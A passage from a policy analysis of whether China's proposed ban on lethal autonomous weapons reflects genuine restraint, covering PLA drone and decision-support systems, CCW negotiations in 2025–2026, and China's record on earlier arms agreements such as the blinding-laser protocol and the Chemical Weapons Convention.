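The evidence on aircraft that carry and release other drones is more limited. Exhibitors at Zhuhai in 2024 showed truck-mounted launch pods and aircraft with modules for launching swarms in flight. The American report again classed the advanced swarming manoeuvres as aspirations. In December 2024, China launched its first Type 076 assault ship, which has an electromagnetic catapult and probably room for drones.

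These carriers can make it harder for people to stop the drones, because it is harder to keep in radio contact with small drones released far from their operators. Once the aircraft that dropped a swarm heads back to base, the swarm may have no link at all unless that aircraft, a satellite or another drone relays the signal. How the drones would select targets cannot be inferred from any of these carriers.

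The PLA has asked manufacturers and researchers for hardware and software for robot dogs and humanoid robots. These requests show the PLA's interest, but too little is public about how any armed model finds or chooses its targets to tell which of the five traits it has.

### Software that advises commanders

Many of the PLA's AI projects involve no weapon. Probasco and colleagues found that its requests to industry included decision-support systems, tools for improving sensors and algorithms for merging data, across every domain of war. The Pentagon also expects language models to help the PLA make military decisions by answering questions, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). China's commercial models, such as DeepSeek's, are obvious candidates.

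Kong (2026), in *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting*, reports that Chinese researchers described an AI agent that analyses satellite data using a set of software tools. The researchers claim that it cuts analysis time and gets round obstacles without human intervention. The agent automates part of the work of finding and identifying targets, but selecting and engaging them are separate steps that people can still perform themselves.

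Software that draws up a list of targets can still largely determine what is struck before an officer sees the list, and some of the Chinese experts whom Bresnick studied worry about automation bias. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* also suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit the usefulness of its decision aids. The PLA may gain little speed from them, since a recommendation that software produces in seconds saves little time if several headquarters have to approve it.

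### Armed drones for export

China has supplied armed drones of the Caihong (CH) and Wing Loong families to Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iraq, Morocco, Myanmar, Pakistan, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Crews normally operate these aircraft by remote control. China is also offering more advanced models. *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026) reports that a CASC subsidiary planned to exhibit full-scale operational examples of its upgraded CH-7 and CH-9 at the December 2026 airshow. The CH-7 is a high-altitude drone designed for intense combat.

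Some Chinese manufacturers have advertised drones as fully autonomous, including those Mark Esper warned about in 2019. Sales of armed Chinese drones are well documented, but the sale of a drone advertised as autonomous would not prove that the buyer received an autonomous targeting mode, that the mode worked, or that anyone used it in combat. An investigator would need the software, the flight logs or a wreck with readable memory to settle these points. Nobody appears to have published such an examination of a Chinese export, so the sale of drones that choose their own targets remains an advertising claim.

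A use-only ban would not prevent such sales. A treaty modelled on the blinding-laser protocol would also forbid transfers, but only of drones with all five traits, which probably no one would want to buy.

### Five systems and five traits

The table compares the better-documented systems with China's definition. "No sign" means that neither manufacturers nor outside observers have reported the trait, which is weaker than evidence that the weapon lacks it.

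| System | Lethality | Autonomy | Impossibility for termination | Indiscriminate killing | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas swarm | Yes | Not as shown; other modes unknown | Unknown | No | No, by CETC's account of swarms |
| FH-97A | Yes, by design | Unknown | Probably not, as it must return and land | No sign | No sign |
| Air-launched swarms | Depends on the payload | Unknown | Unknown | No sign | No sign |
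| Caihong and Wing Loong exports | Yes | No, in normal use | No, in normal use | No | No sign |
| Decision aids | No | No, if people choose and attack the target | No | No | Unknown |

On this evidence, China's ban would not cover any of the five systems. The export drones are lethal but have none of the other traits, as far as anyone has shown. The decision aids are not lethal in China's sense, because they carry no payload. The Atlas comes closest but lacks two of the traits.

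The swarm distinguishes between targets and does not evolve, so it lacks two of the five traits in China's definition. Removing any single trait from the definition would therefore not bring it under the ban, because it would still lack at least one of the remaining four. The same applies to the FH-97A and the air-launched swarms, unless they have abilities that nobody has reported.

The outcome could change if states removed both conditions, because the ban would then cover any weapon that was lethal, worked without people and could not be stopped. CETC has not published the facts needed to judge whether the Atlas would meet that test, such as whether its operator can leave it to complete an attack alone and what the drones do when jamming cuts the link. It claims that swarms recover by themselves from interrupted communications, which could mean that they fly home, circle until the signal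 returns or continue the attack. Wang and Yan would have them continue the attack. What the drones do when they lose the link also affects whether the swarm could count as acceptable under China's 2022 paper.

The PLA's weapons may soon be capable of evolution, because CETC is trying to achieve it. Its institute counts autonomous learning and evolution among the five abilities of an effective swarm and, in Liang's summary, describes fully autonomous evolution during operation as "the next frontier". China's diplomats list evolution as a characteristic of an unacceptable weapon. The two positions do not necessarily conflict, since CETC may intend to keep the learning within limits that people expect.

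If CETC succeeds, though, a future swarm could be lethal, autonomous, impossible to recall and able to evolve. It would then fall outside the ban only because it could tell targets apart, so removing the condition on indiscriminate killing would be enough to prohibit it.

The GGE's working definition gives a different result because it depends on what a weapon can do. If CETC's claims are accurate, the Atlas would meet the definition, whether or not its crew lets the software attack unaided. The export drones would fall outside it unless someone established that they had an autonomous mode. Decision aids are harder to classify. The definition covers technical components that operate together with a weapon, so a program that passed targets straight to a missile battery might count, while one that reported to an officer would not.

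### What Chinese experts doubt

Chinese defence experts are often less confident than the manufacturers. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, people in the arms industry 16 and academics at other universities 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also treated recommendations as evidence of weakness. An author who urges the PLA to develop better sensors, for example, probably thinks its current ones are inadequate.

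Many of the authors did not trust the technology. They complained that nobody could explain how machine-learning systems reached their conclusions or predict how they would behave in unfamiliar conditions. Some feared losing control of the systems. Others pointed out that an enemy could fool image recognition with specially altered inputs or corrupt the training data. Some wrote that AI could not make value judgements or tell combatants from non-combatants. Most of those Bresnick cites also thought that AI and other new technologies could make war between major powers more likely or harder to contain.

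A lack of usable data was another common worry. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA still kept some records on paper and seldom digitised them. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data of its own, and exercises do not match the scale and intensity of real fighting. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label correctly, since each side tries to deceive the other. Baughman, an analyst quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found similar complaints in PLA media about the data available for language models.

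Some authors also doubted that sensors could tell warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters, which would be a serious weakness in the Taiwan Strait. Others thought that military networks could not carry all the video that drones produce. Limited bandwidth makes autonomy more attractive, because a drone that analyses its own images needs to send fewer of them to an operator. But the operator then sees less, which makes the drone harder to supervise.

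Bresnick cautions that the articles may have been written without knowledge of the PLA's most secret work, and that censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. The articles are also old by the standards of AI, and their complaint that software could not reason or handle abstract concepts is weaker now. But the PLA still lacks combat experience, and better models cannot make up for sensors that fail to detect a target.

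An earlier CSET study likewise found that Chinese experts rated American military AI above their own. Despite such doubts, the experts in Bresnick's sample generally wanted China to keep developing the weapons. They suggested remedies such as algorithms that learn from small samples, better simulations, closer teamwork between people and machines, and help from commercial firms with processing data.

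They were also concerned about weak testing standards, and corruption makes that problem worse. The U.S. Department of Defense says that in March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, criticised suppliers' low-quality equipment and false reports to the commission's leaders. He was reportedly detained a year later. Commanders who cannot rely on reports about ordinary equipment will find it even harder to know whether a swarm's software recognises targets as well as its maker claims, or whether its recall command works under jamming.

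These doubts give the PLA practical reasons to keep people involved, which fits what China's diplomats say about human control. If the experts are right about sensors and data, a PLA weapon is far more likely to choose its targets badly than to kill regardless of target, and the proposed ban would not cover bad targeting.

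## Whether China accepts limits that would cost it something

China's proposed ban would not cover any of the Chinese weapons that outsiders can describe in any detail, so China can keep proposing it without giving up any of those weapons. Its response to other states' proposals is a better test, because some would cover weapons the PLA wants. A hedging government would resist those proposals, while one with a consistent policy of human control would sometimes accept a rule that inconvenienced its armed forces.

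### Votes in the General Assembly

Every autumn since 2023, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons, and the full Assembly has voted some weeks later. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number of states in favour in October 2026.

| First Committee vote | Main request | States in favour | China |
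|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the UN Secretary-General on governments' views | 164 | Abstained |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 | In favour |
| 2025 | Completion of the GGE's elements | 156 | Abstained |
| 2026 | Not established | 163 | Not established |

Russia voted against the first three resolutions. The United States supported those of 2023 and 2024 and opposed that of 2025.

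China's 2024 vote for consultations on autonomous weapons is the hardest of its votes to explain as hedging. The consultations briefly moved discussion out of the CCW, where China has a veto, and opened it to every UN member. But they had no power to decide anything, so China risked little by agreeing to them.

China's abstention in 2025 fits the hedging view better. China could have shown, at little risk, that it wanted a treaty by joining the 156 states that supported a non-binding text, which the United States and Russia opposed. Defenders of China's policy can reply that many states wanted to use the completed elements to start negotiations, whereas China wanted agreement on definitions first. A government that wants a treaty but disagrees about when to start negotiating could reasonably abstain.

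The 2026 vote total is consistent with China either voting in favour or abstaining again. Even a vote in favour would be weak evidence of restraint, because a General Assembly resolution of this kind does not oblige any state to give up a weapon.

### "When the conditions are mature"

China addressed the timing of a binding instrument in two speeches to the First Committee. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024), it called such an instrument necessary "when conditions are ripe" and hoped that states would agree on definition, characterisation and scope as soon as possible. In the ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), it supported negotiating an instrument "when the conditions are mature" and said that states should first seek consensus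 on working characterisations and scope.

China's wording shifted slightly towards delaying negotiations. In 2024 it hoped for early agreement on definitions, without clearly making that a condition for negotiations. In 2025 it placed the agreement before negotiations.

China has asked since 2016 for definitions to be settled early, and there are good reasons to do so, but states usually work out a treaty's exact scope while they negotiate it. Pakistan told the GGE in August 2026 that no arms control instrument under the CCW had begun with a perfect description of its subject. China has not said how precise the agreed definitions must be or who decides when conditions are mature. Because the CCW works by consensus, any state that wants to postpone a treaty, including China, can do so by declining to agree on its scope.

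In its November 2025 working paper, China asked the GGE for substantive progress "as soon as possible" but did not mention a binding instrument. It noted its annual donations to the CCW's support unit. In 2026 China was also one of six countries that paid for ten delegates to attend the GGE, but none of these payments limit its weapons.

### What the rolling text would have required

The GGE on LAWS, in its rolling text of December 2025, characterised an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon would still count if an operator had set the parameters of its targets, or if someone used it only to damage objects. States left open whether to exclude certain types later.

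This definition is far broader than China's five-part one, because it does not require a weapon to be indiscriminate, impossible to stop or able to evolve. But since China's five traits now describe only the weapons to be banned, a fairer comparison is with the draft's prohibitions and safeguards, which address many of the same dangers separately.

| Trait | China's 2022 proposal | Rolling text of December 2025 |
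|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Required for a ban | Weapon still counts if a particular use kills no one |
| Autonomy | Required for a ban, throughout the task | Part of the definition, for identifying, selecting and engaging |
| Impossibility for termination | Required for a ban | States should ensure timely deactivation, or self-destruction or self-deactivation |
| Indiscriminate killing | Required for a ban | Enough for a ban on use if the weapon is inherently indiscriminate |
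| Evolution | Required for a ban | States should prevent significant changes to the mission without human intervention |

Under the rolling text, unlike under China's proposal, a drone that could recognise tanks would still need a way to be deactivated. The word "should" makes this weaker than a prohibition, but it would still be awkward for the PLA. Commanders who want a swarm to fight on after losing its radio link would have to limit in advance where it went, how long it operated and how many attacks it made.

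The draft also went beyond the use-only ban that China supported in 2018. It would have barred states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. States could have kept a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have had to destroy these weapons when they no longer needed them.

On 3 September 2026, the GGE's chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters from the draft report. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. The chair did not name the delegations that objected. China did not speak in the discussion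 that morning, so it did not have to say publicly whether it would accept a limit on making these weapons.

### What China tried to change

China spoke about the definition on 31 August, the first day of the GGE's last session. The United Nations transcript was produced by speech-recognition software, so it gives the sense of the statement but perhaps not its exact words. China approved of the paragraph's general structure, but warned that too narrow a definition would leave loopholes and too broad a one would hold back future technology. It asked for two changes that would both have narrowed the definition.

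China wanted to delete a sentence from the draft which said that a weapon designed or programmed to attack a set of potential targets can still count as autonomous, even if people chose that set or the targets' characteristics. China found the sentence vague and feared that it might cover missiles. Many missiles steer themselves towards a target in the last part of their flight, and some may have to pick one ship out of several. But the next sentence of the draft already excluded a weapon if people had chosen its specific target or group of targets. Brazil understood that exclusion as meant to keep existing fire-and-forget weapons out of the definition.

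The sentence matters more for newer weapons. Pakistan called it the heart of the paragraph, and gave the example of a munition that searches a wide area for a category of objects and selects which ones to strike. Without the sentence, a state could more easily argue that choosing the category was human intervention, and that the munition was therefore not autonomous. It could make the same argument about a drone that hunts armoured vehicles, or about the Atlas swarm if the swarm can do what CETC claims.

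Neither Russia nor the United States asked to delete the sentence that day. Russia called the subparagraph containing it an elegant balance and wanted only a stylistic cut. The United States wanted to remove the words about characteristics because it thought the rest of the sentence already covered the criteria for choosing targets. On this point, China sought a narrower definition than either country.

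China also wanted the text to say that autonomous weapons are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. That wording could exclude many weapons, because armed forces and manufacturers can describe them as designed to destroy equipment. The maker of a drone that hits a tank could say it was built to destroy the vehicle, even though the strike would probably kill the crew. Switzerland warned that the wording would shift attention from what a weapon can do to its stated purpose. Ireland said it would create another loophole, according to the United Nations transcript.

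India preferred "designed to" but did not insist on it. It noted that the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons uses the phrase "primarily designed to", which has led to disputes. White phosphorus is the usual example. It can cause severe burns, but states can argue that a shell containing it falls outside the protocol because the shell's main purpose is to make smoke.

China had more support for mentioning lethality. Russia wanted the definition to refer to causing death, the United States and India preferred "lethal force", and South Korea would accept either. Panama objected that humanitarian law also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. A revised draft included "with lethal force", which Israel welcomed, according to the United Nations transcript. States adopted a version that refers to loss of life.

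China did not get the other changes. The agreed definition depends on a weapon's capability, not its purpose. In his statement of 4 September, the chair referred to the sentence China had wanted to delete as still part of the text.

### Joining the consensus

China did not block the report, although it could have done so alone. The United Nations transcript shows that only Turkey replied when the chair recorded these understandings. Turkey stated for the record that the elements created no new legal obligations and should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. The delegations adopted the report later that evening in another room, so China may have entered a reservation there. At a preparatory meeting the following week, however, China welcomed the adoption and expressed no reservation about the text.

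China argued for a narrower definition of autonomous weapons, lost on two points and accepted the result. It will now find it harder to claim that a weapon is not autonomous merely because people specified the type of target. China's acceptance is some evidence against the hedging view, under which it would have been expected to resist a broader definition.

But China gave up little by making this concession. The definition is provisional and bans nothing, so China can accept it and still propose to ban very few of the weapons it covers. By then, states had also removed the paragraph on manufacturing, which might have restricted what the PLA could build.

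The report also requires "control and human judgment" over autonomous weapons. China could accept this more easily than the United States could. Varella (2026) writes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the American delegation refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. China already referred to human control in its own statements. Accepting the requirement would have constrained China only if the text had specified how much control each weapon needed and let others check compliance.

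### Who was ready to negotiate

China could have shown that it wanted a treaty by joining the states ready to negotiate one. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) praised the draft for combining prohibitions on some weapons with restrictions on others. China did not sign the statement, although it had proposed the same two-part structure in 2022.

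Varella reports that support grew to more than 70 states during the March 2026 session, partly because a group of African states joined. On 31 August Brazil again spoke for a group of states, this time 39 CCW parties, which still did not include China. The group did include France and Pakistan, which buys Chinese armed drones. In 2018 France had rejected negotiations while China called for a ban. By 2026 France, unlike China, was ready to negotiate from a text that would cover many real weapons.

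China may have held back because it did not think states had settled the treaty's scope, which would be consistent with what it said in 2025. But the states in Brazil's group did not think the draft was perfect either, and they were willing to resolve the remaining disagreements in negotiations. China's insistence on agreement beforehand gave it more control over whether those negotiations began.

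### The November 2026 Review Conference

At the September preparatory meeting, China said it expected the Review Conference to reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" through consensus. That wording was compatible with either a mandate to negotiate or further discussion. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and warned that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.

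The conference opened on 16 November. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Edwards (2026) reported that the United States was expected to oppose negotiations on a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots told Edwards that 130 countries supported a binding instrument and about a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia, opposed it.

*UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, describes how Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a mandate to negotiate a treaty within a year. The push failed on 21 November, after an all-night session, because delegates could not overcome Russian objections. They settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding.

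States now have two years to develop these rules. *AI arms safety* (2026), a report by the broadcaster CNA, attributed the weaker agreement to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. It did not name China among the opponents, and China was not one of the seven states that led the push for a treaty.

The outcome suited China's stated position. The talks remain in the CCW, every state keeps its veto, and states do not yet have to decide whether the result will be binding. Because Russia objected, China also did not have to block a negotiating mandate itself. This is consistent with hedging by China, but also with a sincere wish for the major powers to agree before negotiations began.

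Nevertheless, China became less eager to start negotiations as supporting them became more likely to lead to a treaty that covered its own weapons, which supports the hedging view. Its 2018 call for a protocol had little chance of leading to negotiations. By 2026, many states wanted to negotiate from a detailed text they already had, and campaigners wanted to move the talks out of the CCW.

China's formula will be easier to judge over the next two years, because states have agreed on a working definition and so largely met one of the conditions China set in 2025. If China now argues for a binding instrument and proposes a scope that includes some weapons the PLA wants, the formula will look like a genuine sequence of steps towards a treaty. It will look like a way to postpone one if China reopens the definition or asks for more talks before any decision on legal force.

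### The military AI summits

Since 2023 governments have also met at summits on the responsible military use of AI, which cover much more than autonomous weapons. At the summit in The Hague in February 2023, China, the United States and dozens of other states endorsed a general call to action. The call was not binding and did not require any state to give up a weapon.

China did not endorse the "blueprint for action" at the Seoul summit in September 2024, although the United States did. The blueprint was also non-binding, but it gave more detail on how states should apply human control and manage risks. Neither country joined the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. Geopolitechs reports that Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, promoted "human-centered" military AI at that summit.

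China accepted the most general of these texts and declined the later ones, which fits the hedging view. It may also have preferred to work through the UN, where it has more influence than at summits organised by the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain. Dislike of the organisers cannot be the whole explanation, because China accepted the text from the 2023 summit, which the Netherlands hosted and South Korea helped to organise.

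The refusals are also evidence against a cruder version of the hedging view, in which China says whatever will earn it praise. China could have signed the Seoul blueprint for the credit and then ignored it. Instead, it gave up some goodwill to avoid a commitment that no one could have enforced. This suggests that Chinese officials read even non-binding texts carefully and think they may be held to them later.

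### Human control over nuclear weapons

China accepted a clearer limit two months after the Seoul summit, when Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and did not provide for inspections. But it came from Xi himself, so any gap between China's diplomats and the PLA matters less here than in Geneva.

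The commitment could put China at a small disadvantage. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want a system that can retaliate without them, and the Soviet Union built a partly automated one during the Cold War. If China keeps to the statement, it cannot let software make the final decision to launch, even if it fears such an attack.

China probably gave up little in practice, because the Party has particular reason to keep nuclear weapons under its own command. No public evidence suggested that China planned to let a machine decide to launch them, and the United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments in 2022. The statement also leaves China free to use AI to detect incoming missiles, analyse the warning and suggest a response. Such software could leave leaders with little time or reason to question its advice, even though they would still make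 the final decision.

The statement is consistent with China's general support for human control, but a hedging government could also make this promise without giving up much. It shows that China does not always ask for a detailed definition before it accepts a limit, since Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use without first agreeing on what makes a nuclear command system unacceptable. China has insisted on settling the definitions first for autonomous weapons, where the PLA has much more to gain from removing people from decisions.

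## How China has treated earlier weapons agreements

China has proposed a narrow rule on autonomous weapons and delayed broader ones. Its record on earlier agreements shows whether it keeps narrow promises and whether it has ever accepted a broad one that required its armed forces to give something up.

| Commitment | What it limits | What it leaves free | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Use and transfer | Development, production and storage | None |
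| No first use of nuclear weapons, 1964 | First use | Development, possession and retaliation | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Development, production, storage, transfer and use | Chemicals for peaceful purposes and some for policing | Declarations and inspections |
| Chinese-Russian draft space treaty, 2008 | Weapons in orbit and force against space objects | Building and testing anti-satellite missiles on the ground | None in the draft |

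### What the laser protocol forbids

The CCW's parties adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which China names as its model, in Vienna in October 1995. It bans using laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or destroy sensors. The protocol does not prohibit blindness that these uses cause incidentally, but armies must take feasible precautions against it, such as training their soldiers.

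States may also continue to develop, make and store the banned weapons. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recounts the negotiations from the ICRC's side. Ten states wanted to ban production. Four states objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate, and the chairman thought it would need intrusive inspections. Austria proposed that parties at least consult one another about compliance problems. India supported the proposal, but it was also dropped for lack of time.

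The delegates were more careful about the definition. The draft covered weapons "specifically designed" to blind. The American delegation thought this included weapons that also had other functions, while France thought it did not. At the ICRC's urging, the delegates settled the matter by covering weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the ban by giving a blinding laser a second use.

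China has borrowed the protocol's limited scope for its five-part definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, but not the wording that stops manufacturers from designing around the protocol.

### A Chinese laser already on sale

In the spring of 1995 the state-owned arms maker Norinco exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major application. According to the maker's specifications, given in Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the laser weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod and could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres. It could injure the eyes of someone looking through a magnifying sight at almost five kilometres, and cause temporary flash blindness at ten.

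China was not unusual in this. The United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons by some estimates, and in August 1995 it ordered fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. The next day the US defence secretary, William Perry, backed a ban on lasers designed to blind permanently. The army cancelled the rifle laser during the Vienna conference.

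Before the conference, China had said only that the talks should concentrate on landmines. On 26 September, less than four weeks after Perry's announcement, its delegate said China was ready to negotiate. According to Doswald-Beck, China then opposed a German draft that would have banned only orders to blind people, because it would not have covered a soldier who blinded someone on his own initiative. When the conference ended, China welcomed the protocol and urged all states to ratify it. By mid-1996 Norinco appeared to have withdrawn the ZM-87 from the market, and China joined the protocol in 1998.

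China accepted a ban on blinding lasers that covered one of its own weapons, the ZM-87. As far as anyone can tell, its proposed ban on autonomous weapons would not cover any weapon it has. But China probably gave up little by accepting the laser ban. People who had worked on the American programmes told Human Rights Watch that such lasers had very limited military value and that the operator could not easily tell whether the beam had hit anything. China could also lawfully keep any ZM-87s it had already made.

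### Lasers since 1998

In December 2015, PLA Daily reported that China had been updating its "home-made blinding laser weapons". The American news site Washington Free Beacon called this an apparent violation of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons in its article *Chinese Military Using Blinding Laser Weapons*, and quoted a State Department official who was concerned about it. The article also described drawings in the Chinese newspaper Global Times that showed soldiers firing the lasers at enemy troops.

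Possessing the weapons does not violate the protocol, even if they can blind permanently. Using them in war or selling them would violate it only if their makers designed them to do so. Rick Fisher, an American analyst, told the Free Beacon that China was probably marketing the lasers abroad, though he had not seen them on sale at arms fairs. The Singaporean institute RSIS (2018) lists five Chinese hand-held models and describes them as weapons that dazzle soldiers or their optical devices. Popular Science's *Chinese Soldiers Have Laser Guns* pointed out that lasers aimed at the sensors of vehicles, aircraft and robots are lawful.

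Doswald-Beck notes that any laser that blinds temporarily at one range will blind permanently at a shorter one. A government can therefore call such a weapon a dazzler and stay within the protocol, even though it would permanently blind a person standing close enough. Human Rights Watch (1998), writing about American programmes, warned that dazzlers could make the ban meaningless.

Foreign governments have accused China of pointing lasers at their crews on several occasions:

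- In 2018 the Pentagon said that Chinese nationals had repeatedly aimed military-grade lasers at American aircraft in Djibouti, where both countries have bases. Two pilots suffered minor eye injuries, according to AFP's *US military pilots injured by Chinese lasers in Djibouti* (2018).
- In February 2023 a Chinese coast guard ship twice shone a green laser at a Philippine vessel and temporarily blinded the crew on its bridge, according to the Philippine Coast Guard's *PCG statement on Chinese vessel using laser at PCG ship in Ayungin* (2023). China said its crew had used hand-held devices to measure the ship's distance and speed.
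- In July 2025 Germany said that a Chinese warship had aimed a laser at one of its reconnaissance aircraft over the Red Sea, which then abandoned its mission. China replied that this did not match the facts as it knew them (BBC's *China rejects German claim it targeted military plane with laser*).

None of these governments reported permanent blindness. If the accusations are true, Chinese crews were willing to risk other people's eyesight, but they did not break the protocol, because all three incidents happened in peacetime, when it does not apply. Austria had wanted the protocol to apply at all times, but delegates accepted a Chinese proposal to limit it to wars between states and civil wars, the same scope as the revised landmines protocol.

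Nobody has shown that China used a banned laser in war or sold one after 1998. But China has not fought a war since then, and no inspector has examined its lasers. The U.S. State Department (2025) reports every year on whether other countries keep their arms agreements, but the conventional-weapons part of its 2025 report deals with a European accord on military transparency, so the lack of a finding there is not evidence that China has complied.

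The lasers China now promotes most are for use against drones. *China showcases portable laser weapons for a single soldier* (Wei, 2026) describes models shown in Beijing in June 2026. *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment* (Feng, 2026) describes an October broadcast of a live-fire drill in which an army brigade dazzled the sensors of a drone swarm. The protocol allows both the portable lasers and the dazzling of drone sensors, which suggests that it has constrained the PLA little.

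### No first use of nuclear weapons

When China first tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964, it promised never to be the first to use one, at any time or under any circumstances. The pledge is unilateral and does not limit how many warheads China can build. In *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, Sun (2026) told a UN conference in April 2026 that the policy "will not change" and called on the nuclear powers to negotiate a no-first-use treaty or at least issue a joint political statement.

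For more than sixty years, China has kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. This is limited evidence that the promise restrains it, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, including those that reserve the right to use one first. Nobody can verify in advance that China will keep the promise. For decades, though, the way China kept its forces gave outsiders some reassurance. It had few missiles and probably stored most of its warheads apart from them, which would have made a surprise attack difficult.

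In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Defense estimated that China now had nuclear warheads numbering in the low 600s and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also built three large fields of missile silos and is developing the ability to launch when it detects an incoming attack. Critics argue that these forces would give Chinese leaders options for first use that they previously lacked. A launch on warning would be consistent with China's no-first-use pledge if the attack were real, but after a false alarm it would be first use. The Pentagon has also suggested that China might use nuclear weapons first if it were losing a conventional war over Taiwan and the Party's survival were at stake.

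China's defenders can reasonably reply that a country that promises not to strike first needs weapons that can survive a first strike and get through the enemy's defences. Sun complained about the planned American "Golden Dome" missile shield and said that China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires. China's arsenal is still much smaller than that of the United States or Russia. A buildup is therefore compatible with the pledge, though it would also suit a government that no longer believed in the pledge.

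Talks about numbers and deployments might help other countries tell the difference, but China refuses them. Sun said China had "no interest" in the multilateral dialogue Washington has proposed, and insisted that the countries with the largest arsenals must disarm first. Newsday reported that a Chinese delegate in Geneva called three-way talks with the United States and Russia "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible". China said it had notified other countries of missile tests and invited representatives of non-nuclear states to a decommissioned nuclear facility.

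Under a use-only ban on autonomous weapons, China's neighbours would likewise have to judge its intentions from weapons they could not inspect.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that China can accept a broad ban. Parties may not develop, produce, store, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must declare relevant sites, destroy any weapons they have and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). China signed in January 1993 and later declared former chemical weapons production facilities.

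China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) reports 710 on-site inspections by March 2025. It also describes licensing rules for controlled chemicals, export controls, a national office in the industry ministry and local offices in regions with large chemical industries. In 2001 China made it a crime to produce, transport or store poisonous substances illegally in ways that endanger the public. These measures go beyond what a promise not to use chemical weapons would have required.

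The inspections mainly cover sites that governments have declared. A party may demand a "challenge inspection" of any other site, but none ever has, so the OPCW has never used its strongest power to look for hidden work in China.

The United States has said since 2021 that it cannot certify China's compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) bases this on Chinese military scientists' interest in drugs such as fentanyl as weapons, and on other institutes' military research on animal venoms and marine toxins. The finding is milder than those against Russia, Iran, Syria and Burma, which the department certifies as violators. Research on toxins may also serve defence or medicine. China ratified the convention on the same day as the United States, which has since published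 suspicions about Chinese research but no proof of a weapons programme.

China has also argued for a broad reading of the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for law enforcement, which allows the use of toxic chemicals for purposes including riot control. In 2021 the convention's parties decided that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system does not count as law enforcement. China objected, and joined Iran, Russia and Syria in a statement that each state may choose its own policing methods within the limits of the convention. China told American officials that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. As with autonomous weapons, China accepted a prohibition in principle but resisted a wider interpretation of what it covers.

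The Chemical Weapons Convention had unusual advantages for China. It requires Japan to destroy the large numbers of chemical shells it left in China at the end of the Second World War. China gave up weapons of doubtful military value, while the United States and Russia gave up far larger stocks. A ban on autonomous weapons, by contrast, would require China to give up a technology that the PLA considers central to its future.

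### Weapons in space

On 11 January 2007 China used a ground-launched missile to destroy one of its old weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, about 850 kilometres up. The collision left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, many of which will stay in orbit for decades and endanger other countries' spacecraft. China did not confirm the test publicly for almost two weeks.

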